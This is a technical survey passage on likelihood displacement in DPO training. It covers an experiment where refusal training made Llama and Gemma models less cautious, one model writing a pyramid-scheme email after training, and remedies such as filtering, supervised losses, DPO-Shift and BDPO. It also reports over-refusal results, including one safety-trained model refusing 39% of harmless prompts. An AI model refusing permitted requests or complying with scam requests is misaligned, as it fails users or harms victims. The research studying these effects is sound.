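Developers can counter a drop in the probability of chosen answers by adding a supervised loss or by removing the training pairs that cause the drop. Razin and colleagues compared the two approaches while training models to refuse dangerous requests. In this task, probability lost by a refusal can easily go to a harmful answer. Both approaches stopped DPO from making the models less cautious, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised loss did. But the experiment was small, and the approaches also differed in ways other than their treatment of the chosen response.

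### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models from 2024 that already refused most dangerous requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, with about 370 for training and 65 for testing. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

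Because the models were already cautious, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. On the training prompts, DPO cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. Llama had twice refused to write an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after training. Picking the winners of tied pairs at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences did not cause the drops.

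Razin and colleagues compare this to the one-token experiments, in which preferring "No" to "Never" could raise the probability of "Yes". When both answers are refusals, DPO pushes one down and the other up, but both can lose probability to compliant answers.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because refusal rates also fell after training only on pairs with two non-refusals. Those pairs contain no chosen refusal that could lose probability, so the models may have learned from the chosen answers to comply.

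The learning rate may have made the drop larger. The researchers tried five values and kept the largest that still lowered the training loss after one pass through the data. This rate was fifty times the one they used in their experiments on general preference data.

### Which pairs the CHES score flags

The CHES score, introduced in the second section, is high when lowering the probability of the rejected response reduces the probability of the chosen one more than training on each chosen token raises the probability of the others. The term $\langle H_w, H_l\rangle$ measures the reduction, which is largest when the model's internal states are similar for the two responses, and $\|H_w\|^2$ measures the increase.

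The underlying theorem gives each pair of token positions its own coefficient, between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions. The score sets them all to 1. Razin and colleagues justify this by measuring the coefficients on two datasets, where on average over 69% were positive. Since nearly a third were not, the main justification for the score is how well it predicts.

The measure predicted well in the tests on UltraFeedback subsets described earlier, and the researchers found similar results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences, and with IPO in place of DPO. A developer can use it to score a whole dataset in one pass, without training on the data. A simpler measure that compares only the final internal state of each response failed, as edit distance had.

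Because the raw score also reflects length, filtering on it could teach a model to write longer answers. One of the lowest-scoring pairs in UltraFeedback sets a 508-token recipe for crab bisque, the chosen response, against a 16-token placeholder. For the refusal data, the researchers replaced the sums of internal states with averages, $\bar h_w$ and $\bar h_l$:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \langle \bar h_w, \bar h_l\rangle - \|\bar h_w\|^2 = -\langle \bar h_w,\ \bar h_w - \bar h_l\rangle$$

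On the Llama data, pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Filtering by the score therefore mostly removes pairs that don't contrast a refusal with a non-refusal.

### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three changes to the training:

- They added a supervised loss, choosing its weight from 0.01, 0.1 and 1 by the refusal rate on the training prompts. The best weight was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.
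- They replaced the models' own answers with answers from a range of other models that people had labelled. In every pair, the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected one was not.
- They kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores.

The table gives the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability on the training data, over three runs.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
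|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| DPO with supervised loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO on human-labelled answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with the supervised loss |

Filtering produced more refusals than the supervised loss, even though the chosen answers became much less likely. The probability lost through this likelihood displacement presumably went to other refusals. The exact wording of a refusal hardly matters for this task, so a loss can keep the log-probability of the chosen wording high and still be the less effective remedy.

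The supervised weights are hard to interpret for the reasons given earlier. With β at 0.1, the starting weight ratio is 3 for Llama and 21 for Gemma if the loss is summed over tokens, but only 1.02 and 1.2 if it is averaged over a 100-token answer. Gemma's best weight was the largest tested, so a larger one might have done better. The IPO version needed a weight of 1,000 for both models because the IPO loss is on a much larger scale.

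### Why filtering had an advantage

Part of the advantage probably comes from the labels. A supervised loss imitates the chosen answer in every pair, including pairs in which both answers comply with the dangerous request. The published rates give a rough idea of how common these were. If 74.4% of Llama's answers were refusals and both answers were refusals in at least 70% of pairs, then at most 9% of pairs contained one of each. In at least 21%, both answers complied. A Llama model that copied the chosen answers perfectly would therefore refuse at most 79% of the training prompts, little more than before training. For Gemma, the same calculation gives a limit of 91%. (The estimate is approximate, because the models wrote the training answers at a higher sampling temperature than the researchers used to measure refusals.)

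Filtering removes most of this bad material. But a developer could also remove it without using the model's internal states, by discarding every pair whose two answers have the same label. Razin and colleagues do not report testing this, so their results do not show how much the CHES score adds to the judge's labels. The human-labelled data suggest that the labels matter a great deal. Every pair in that data contrasts a refusal with a non-refusal, and DPO caused no drop with the full number of prompts and no filtering. However, those runs used a learning rate five times lower, which may also have helped.

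The amount of training differed too. Five per cent of 370 pairs is about 18, which is less than one batch of 32, so one pass through the filtered data takes one update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, or about 55, worked equally well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. That could be because the additional pairs were harmful, because there were more updates, or both. Training on a random 5% would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not include such a run. A shorter run could limit the damage, but would not by itself explain why refusals increased.

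The two remedies could also be combined. If the data were filtered to pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, the supervised loss would train the model to imitate only refusals, which might work better than filtering alone. The experiment did not test this, since it applied the supervised loss only to the unfiltered data.

### Whether safety training usually backfires

Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always makes models less safe, and later studies have found that it often makes them safer. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) tested whether models refuse harmless-looking attacks that exploit their access to outside tools. DPO on 4,410 preference pairs improved refusal rates for most of the models, but the improvement was limited, and refusals remained poor by the strictest measure.

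In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) ran a broader test. They fine-tuned base models from eight families to follow instructions, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF, an existing safety dataset. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, were among the best methods at resisting harmful requests. However, both clearly lowered the probability of the chosen answers in the one run whose likelihoods are plotted, on Gemma-2. Displacement and better safety can therefore occur together, as in the filtered runs above.

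The difference in data is a plausible explanation. Models that have only been trained to follow instructions are less likely to start out refusing, and the answers in an existing dataset do not come from the model being trained, so pairs of near-identical refusals should be less common. The backfiring would then matter most to developers who further train an already cautious model on its own answers.

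Refusals can also decline when training does not target safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured the effect of DPO training on ordinary human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The overall refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points in one version of the model and by 6.8 points in a version with more safety material late in pretraining. People comparing everyday answers may prefer the more compliant one, so these declines need not come from displacement.

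### Filtering larger safety datasets

None of these studies repeats the comparison between filtering and a supervised loss. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for filtering itself. It selected 30,000 pairs from a pool of 259,000 drawn from five safety datasets. The method represents each pair by the chosen response's average internal state minus the rejected one's, and the length-normalised CHES score depends on nearly the same difference. DOG-DPO selects pairs with varied differences, whereas CHES filtering ranks each pair separately.

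They also trained on 30,000 random pairs, a control that the refusal experiment lacked. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed, averaged across four benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Gemma3-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 74.6% |
| 30,000 at random | 69.2% | 81.1% |
| 30,000 chosen by DOG-DPO | 77.3% | 96.6% |
| All 259,000 | 74.4% | 97.7% |

With the number of pairs held fixed, careful selection added 8 points for Gemma and 15 for Llama, so the choice of pairs matters independently of their number. However, using all the data did no harm in these runs and gave the best result for Llama, with no sign of the collapse seen with SORRY-Bench.

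When Zhang and colleagues ranked pairs only by the size of the difference and ignored variety, the success rate of attacks from the WildJailbreak benchmark rose from 10.5% to 25.5%. They attribute the rise to selecting many similar, easy pairs. A strict CHES cutoff could have the same weakness on a large dataset, but they tested neither such a cutoff nor a supervised loss.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* objects to filtering more generally, because the discarded pairs may still contain useful information. Its method keeps pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model. It makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each one raises the chosen response's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's, and combines the results into an update. The objection matters little for two refusals that differ only in wording, if the sole aim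 is to increase refusals, but it matters more for general preference data, where two similar answers may differ in one important fact. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering helps with general instruction following.

### The cost in helpfulness

A model that refused every request would have scored perfectly in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues trained only for refusals and did not try to preserve helpfulness, which makes the drop under DPO more striking. But it also means the higher refusal rate after filtering is not necessarily an improvement for users. They do not report testing whether the filtered models refused harmless requests.

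Later work shows that this is a real risk. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments, models trained with DPO and SafeDPO resisted attacks well but refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. Their own method, Suan, adds a penalty that pulls the probabilities of both responses towards their reference levels. It came close to DPO on safety while avoiding most of these drawbacks. They tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for the other methods, and did not test DPO with a supervised loss.

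Data selection can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues also tested SDPO, a method that uses a preliminary DPO run to discard unstable examples. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SDPO reduced the success rate of most attacks to zero, but the model refused 39% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

Adding a supervised loss does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about financial filings, using a length-normalised form of DPO and a supervised weight of 0.5. The chosen answers stayed about as likely as under the reference model. On tasks outside the preference data, accuracy barely changed for extracting details from a filing but fell by 30 points for sorting requests into five categories. The study did not cover refusals, and it had no run without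 the supervised loss, so it cannot show whether the loss reduced the damage or added to it. The result is still a reason to measure performance on ordinary requests directly in safety training, even when the chosen refusals remain about as likely as before.

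## Limiting the push on the rejected response instead

A supervised loss raises the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight by adding to the chosen weight. Reducing the rejected weight also raises this ratio, and for a single pair only the ratio affects the direction of a training step. Several methods reduce the rejected weight, and two others change the objective behind the DPO loss. Of all these methods, only Bounded-DPO comes with a direct comparison against DPO plus a supervised loss.

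The worked example from the second section shows how similar the two approaches are. The gradients have lengths 10 and 15 and an inner product of 120, and plain DPO gives both responses a weight of 0.05. A ratio of 1.5 meets both conditions, since 120 is less than 1.5 × 100 and 1.5 × 120 is less than 225. The last three columns give changes in units of the step size.

| Training | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
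|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.050 | 0.050 | −1.00 | −5.25 | +4.25 |
| Supervised loss, effective weight 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.050 | +1.50 | −2.25 | +3.75 |
| Rejected weight cut by a third | 0.050 | 0.033 | +1.00 | −1.50 | +2.50 |

The last row is two thirds of the one above it, so raising its learning rate by half would make the two steps identical. The steps diverge later in training because a fixed supervised weight makes the ratio of chosen to rejected weight grow, while keeping the rejected weight at two thirds of the chosen weight holds that ratio at 1.5.

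### Scaling down the rejected reward

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\hat r(y_w) - f\,\hat r(y_l)\right)$$

The weight ratio is $1/f$. Compared with a DPO step from the same point, and treating the sigmoid factor as equal for both losses, the scaling changes the chosen log-probability and the margin by

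$$\text{chosen:}\ \ \eta\beta c\,(1-f)\langle g_w, g_l\rangle \qquad\qquad \text{margin:}\ \ \eta\beta c\,(1-f)\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right).$$

Compared with plain DPO, the method makes the chosen response more likely when the inner product is positive and reduces the margin when the inner product is below $\|g_l\|^2$. Plain DPO makes the rejected response less likely under that same upper bound, so the method trades margin for chosen probability on most pairs where DPO was suppressing the rejected response.

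Yang and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback's test pairs and found that the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the margin term was negative for 81.7%. For the other 18% or so, training on the pair itself with DPO already raises the rejected response's probability, and a smaller $f$ raises it faster. They suggest choosing $f$ separately for each pair but did not try it.

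Moving $f$ slightly away from 1 had large effects. With $f$ at 1.05, which puts slightly more weight on the rejected response, the Llama model soon produced unreadable text. With $f$ at 0.95, its perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean token probability, which was therefore 0.22 instead of 0.05.

The similarity between the preferred and rejected gradients may explain why a small reduction in the push on the rejected response can have a large effect. If both gradients have length 10 and their cosine similarity is 0.99, their difference has length 1.4. Leaving out 5% of the rejected gradient adds a vector of length 0.5 to that difference, about a third of the length of the DPO step. This may also be why lightly weighted supervised losses, with starting ratios of 1.1 or less, can visibly change a run.

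The effect on answer quality is less clear. These are scores on MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| $f$ | Weight ratio | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1 | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

A ratio of 2 hurt both models. Scores show no consistent pattern between 0.8 and 0.95, and MT-Bench has only 80 questions. Raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave Qwen its best score, 7.04, but that was the best of 16 settings, and the same schedule left Llama level with DPO. Yang and colleagues also report higher win rates than DPO when $f$ is close to 1. The judge in that test saw the dataset's chosen answer and considered how close each response was to it, which favours any method that keeps the chosen answer likely.

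Yan and colleagues arrived at nearly the same loss, which they call Flex-DPO, by giving the chosen and rejected responses separate coefficients, $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the DPO loss becomes very sensitive to that probability and almost insensitive to the chosen response's probability, so they recommend making the rejected response's probability fall more slowly.

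With coefficients of 0.1 and 0.08, 30.1% of Flex-DPO's solutions earned full marks on one mathematics test and 81.2% on another, compared with 29.9% and 80.2% for DPO. Both differences are within one standard error. The paper does not report results on these tests for DPO with a supervised loss, although it analyses that combination as a second remedy. The closest available comparison is SLiC, which includes a supervised term with a weight of 0.1 and scored 29.3% and 79.7%.

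Scaling the rejected reward does not remove DPO's bad minimum. In the three-response example from the first section, putting half the probability on the worst response is still a minimum for every positive $f$.

### Taking the ratio from the gradients

A fixed $f$ suits some pairs better than others. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* proposes setting the ratio for each pair to $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which amounts to dividing each gradient by its own length:

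$$\eta\beta c\left(\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|} - \frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}\right)$$

With this ratio, each of the two conditions becomes $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle \le \|g_w\|\,\|g_l\|$, which holds for any two vectors. In the example the ratio is 15/10, or 1.5 as above. It is also the geometric mean of the two limits, 1.2 and 1.875, so it is as far as possible from both in relative terms.

No supervised loss can match this for every pair, because it can only raise the ratio above 1. If the gradient lengths in the example are swapped, the ratio has to be below 0.83, and normalising gives 0.67.

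The guarantee covers only one small step on one pair, and the proposal includes no test results. Normalising would also take a lot of computation, because it requires the full gradient of every response separately, whereas ordinary training computes one combined gradient for a whole batch. As a model becomes nearly certain of a chosen response, that response's gradient shrinks towards zero, but normalising would scale it back up to full length. The next two methods adjust the ratio using only log-probabilities, which training computes anyway.

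### Bounded-DPO

Cho and colleagues replace the rejected response's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture of the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

$$L_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

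Setting λ to 1 gives DPO. With λ at 0.5, the recommended value, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability. Suppressing the rejected response completely therefore adds at most 0.69 to the difference in log-ratios, and any further reduction in the loss has to come from the chosen response.

The bounded gradient follows from differentiating the loss with respect to the rejected probability, with $c$ as the sigmoid factor of the new loss:

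$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{BDPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l)} = \frac{\beta c\,\lambda}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)} \le \frac{\beta\lambda}{(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

In DPO the corresponding derivative is $\beta c/\pi_\theta(y_l)$, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Cho and colleagues present this as a source of instability, also for DPO with a supervised loss, whose derivative has the same form. But training changes parameters, not probabilities. Converting to parameters multiplies both expressions by $\pi_\theta(y_l)\,g_l$, and DPO's rejected weight becomes the familiar $\beta c$, which never exceeds β. The practical difference is that BDPO's rejected weight vanishes as the rejected response becomes unlikely:

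$$d_w = \beta c, \qquad d_l = \beta c\,\frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)}, \qquad \frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

The table shows how quickly this happens when β is 0.1 and the chosen response stays at its reference level. Each cell gives the chosen weight, then the rejected weight. The supervised loss has an effective weight of 0.0125, which gives the same starting ratio as DPO-Shift with $f$ at 0.8.

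| Fall in the rejected log-probability | DPO with supervised loss | DPO-Shift | BDPO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 / 0.050 | 0.050 / 0.040 | 0.050 / 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.060 / 0.048 | 0.048 / 0.038 | 0.049 / 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.050 / 0.038 | 0.040 / 0.032 | 0.048 / 0.0003 |
| 20 | 0.024 / 0.012 | 0.017 / 0.013 | 0.048 / 0.000 |

A fall of 5 is small for a long response, so BDPO soon stops pushing the rejected response down, which leaves almost exactly the smooth anchor of mDPO. This explains why BDPO steadily reduced the supervised loss on the chosen responses in the researchers' 100-epoch run, although it contains no such loss.

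BDPO may suppress unwanted text less than its name suggests. In the worked example, its starting ratio of 2 exceeds the upper limit of 1.875, so the rejected response at first becomes more likely. The ratio then falls, and with the gradients held fixed, the rejected response settles about 14% above its original probability. In the researchers' runs the rejected responses did become less likely, presumably because the gradients changed. A developer who mainly wants to remove harmful answers should check that this also happens in their own training.

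Two theorems support the method, both for a dataset with a single pair. One says that the loss is lowest only when the chosen response has all the probability, which removes the bad minimum. The other gives a floor. If training starts at the reference model and the BDPO loss falls at every step, then throughout training

$$\pi_\theta(y_w) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w).$$

If the loss is no higher than at the start, then $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)$ is at least $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$. Since $\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)$ is at least $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, $\pi_\theta(y_w)$ is at least $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)$. With λ at 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability, a drop of 0.69 in log-probability.

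The assumption fails in real training because individual losses can rise while the average falls. With two pairs and β at 0.1, one pair's loss could double while the other's fell to zero, leaving the average unchanged. The first pair's chosen response could then become about 118,000 times less likely.

BDPO did slightly better than a supervised loss. In the small network with four prompts, both methods raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of responses outside the pairs. BDPO stayed closer to the reference model in the 100-epoch run and scored slightly higher on benchmarks. It beat DPO at every λ the researchers tested, so λ may need less careful tuning than a supervised weight, but they did not vary the supervised weight in the benchmark runs.

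### ACPO for vision-language models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that displacement is especially harmful in models that describe images. The chosen and rejected descriptions often share correct words about the image. If those words lose probability, the model may rely on what usually appears in text and mention objects that are not in the image.

Their loss has the same form as DPO-Shift, but training recalculates the coefficient as it goes:

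$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\hat r(y_w) - \hat\alpha\,\hat r(y_l)\right), \qquad \hat\alpha = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{\hat r(y_w) - \tau}{\hat r(y_l)}\right), \qquad \tau = \delta\left(|y_w| + |y_l|\right)$$

The optimiser treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant. In practice the clamp keeps it between 0.3 and 0.95, so the weight ratio lies between 1.05 and 3.3. The target τ for the reward margin grows with response length. While the margin is below τ, $\hat\alpha$ should stay near its upper limit. Once the margin exceeds τ, $\hat\alpha$ shrinks, which weakens the push on the rejected response.

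The published settings limit this relief. With δ at 0.1, two 200-token responses have a target of 40, but the average reward margin in the runs ended near 30. A pair with that margin would still have $\hat\alpha$ at its upper limit, where ACPO is the same as DPO-Shift with $f$ at 0.95. When a pair does reach its target, the expression inside the sigmoid equals τ, or more if $\hat\alpha$ has hit its lower limit. The sigmoid factor is then at most 0.12 for responses totalling 20 tokens and 0.00005 for 100 tokens, so both pushes have almost stopped by then unless the responses are short.

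The case where the rejected response becomes slightly more likely than under the reference model may matter more. The rejected response's implicit reward then turns positive and $\hat\alpha$ drops to 0.3, so the chosen response gets over three times the weight of the rejected one, just when the rejected one has become more likely. This can happen early in training, when the sigmoid factor is still large. Huang and colleagues discuss only negative rejected rewards, which they consider typical.

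They used about 320,000 proprietary pairs to train two InternVL3 models that had not yet gone through preference training. The table shows scores on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are absent from an image.

| Training | InternVL3 14B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.95 | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

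DPO made both models slightly worse on this test, and ACPO made them slightly better. DPO-Shift with a constant coefficient nearly matched ACPO on the larger model. ACPO also raised the larger model's score for following instructions about images from 0.48 to 0.57, while DPO raised it to 0.50.

The average chosen reward ended near +10 with ACPO and +2 with DPO, while the margins were similar. DPO's POPE score was worse even though its positive reward means that the chosen responses became more likely on average. Their average log-probability rose early in training and then partly fell back. The comparison leaves out mixed preference optimisation, which InternVL3's developers used and which includes a supervised loss, so it does not show whether ACPO improves on adding such a loss.

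### A different penalty for leaving the reference model

DPO's implicit reward follows from the KL penalty in the older reinforcement-learning objective. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces this penalty with a more general one. If $t$ is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, an f-divergence is the average of some function $f(t)$ over the reference model's responses, with $f(1) = 0$. (This $f$ is unrelated to the coefficient in DPO-Shift.) The loss becomes

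$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\right).$$

For the KL divergence, $f(t) = t\log t$ and $f'(t) = \log t + 1$. The constant cancels, leaving the DPO loss. Earlier work had required $f$ to be convex. The paper shows that, when $f'$ has a limit at zero, the derivation works if and only if that limit is minus infinity. This condition ensures that the best policy gives every response nonzero probability.

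A second requirement concerns displacement. The same loss also follows from a flawed objective that penalises only responses in the dataset. Moving probability to other responses then incurs no penalty, and the penalty on a dataset response is lowest at the minimum of $f$. Suppose this minimum is at $t = m$, with $m \le 1$, and some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it. Then the best policy gives every dataset response at most $m$ times its reference probability. For the KL divergence, $m = 1/e$, so the chosen and rejected responses would both lose at least 63% of their probability.

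To resist displacement, $f$ must therefore have its minimum at 1 or above. The paper proves that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. The result also concerns only the best solutions of an objective, which training may not reach.

SquaredPO, the paper's example, uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. The implicit reward becomes $\beta(\log t)/t$. The paper interprets this as DPO with a β that grows as a response becomes less likely, which should counteract a fall in the chosen response. Writing $s$ for $\log t$, the two weights are

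$$d_w = \beta c\,(1 - s_w)\,e^{-s_w}, \qquad d_l = \beta c\,(1 - s_l)\,e^{-s_l}.$$

The rejected weight has the same form, and the rejected response usually loses more log-probability than the chosen one. If it has lost 3 units while the chosen response is unchanged, the rejected weight is 80 times the chosen weight. SquaredPO therefore tends to lower the ratio of chosen to rejected weight, unlike every other method in this section.

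The method's resistance to displacement must come from somewhere else, probably from stopping early. With the paper's β of 0.01, the rejected weight in this situation grows from 0.005 at the start to 0.28 after a fall of 3, returns to 0.005 after a fall of 5, and is practically zero after a fall of 6. By then the sigmoid factor has shut off both pushes. The chosen weight turns negative once the chosen response is more than $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as under the reference model. Within these limits, a pair's own updates can move a response of ordinary length very little.

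The experiments are consistent with this account. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the starting model's. The third column shows χPO, the DPO variant described earlier, which has a stronger penalty.

| Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
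| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO deteriorated badly with repeated passes, while SquaredPO did not. But SquaredPO never clearly improved on the starting model, so part of its stability may come from changing the model little. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though much less. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Under DPO on this dataset, chosen responses therefore seldom recovered from an early fall. The paper did not test a supervised loss, which might also have prevented this continued decline.

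### Completing DPO's regulariser

Proximalised preference optimisation (PRO) keeps DPO's implicit reward but traces the problem to a missing part of the loss. If Δ is the reward margin, the DPO loss for one pair splits exactly into two terms:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta + R(\Delta), \qquad R(\Delta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

The first term rewards a larger margin. The second is a regulariser that is lowest when the two implicit rewards are equal. It needs no preference label, so it could apply to any two responses. Ordinary DPO applies it only to labelled pairs, so nothing in the loss opposes both implicit rewards falling together.

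Extending the regulariser to other responses provides that opposition. In the three-response example, suppose β is 1 and the loss also includes $R$, with equal weight, for the two comparisons missing from the data (a against c and b against c).

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Minimum with the complete regulariser | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

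The loss now has a unique minimum, where every response keeps some probability. Response c can no longer take half of the probability, because that would raise its implicit reward far above b's. Unlike a supervised loss, the extra terms don't push all the probability onto the chosen response.

They affect both weights. Let $v_w$ and $v_l$ be the chosen and rejected implicit rewards minus that of c. Then

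$$d_w = \beta\left[c_\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2} - \sigma(v_w)\right], \qquad d_l = \beta\left[c_\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2} + \sigma(v_l)\right],$$

where $c_\Delta$ is DPO's sigmoid factor. If both responses fall below c, the chosen weight grows and the rejected weight shrinks, as displacement requires. If the chosen response rises well above c, its weight shrinks, which prevents the one-sided imitation that a fixed supervised weight can cause. The extra terms also push on c itself, so the two weights no longer describe the whole step.

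A language model has too many possible responses to compare them all, so PRO approximates the complete regulariser. How well PRO protects a real model therefore depends on how well the approximation represents the text that would otherwise gain probability.
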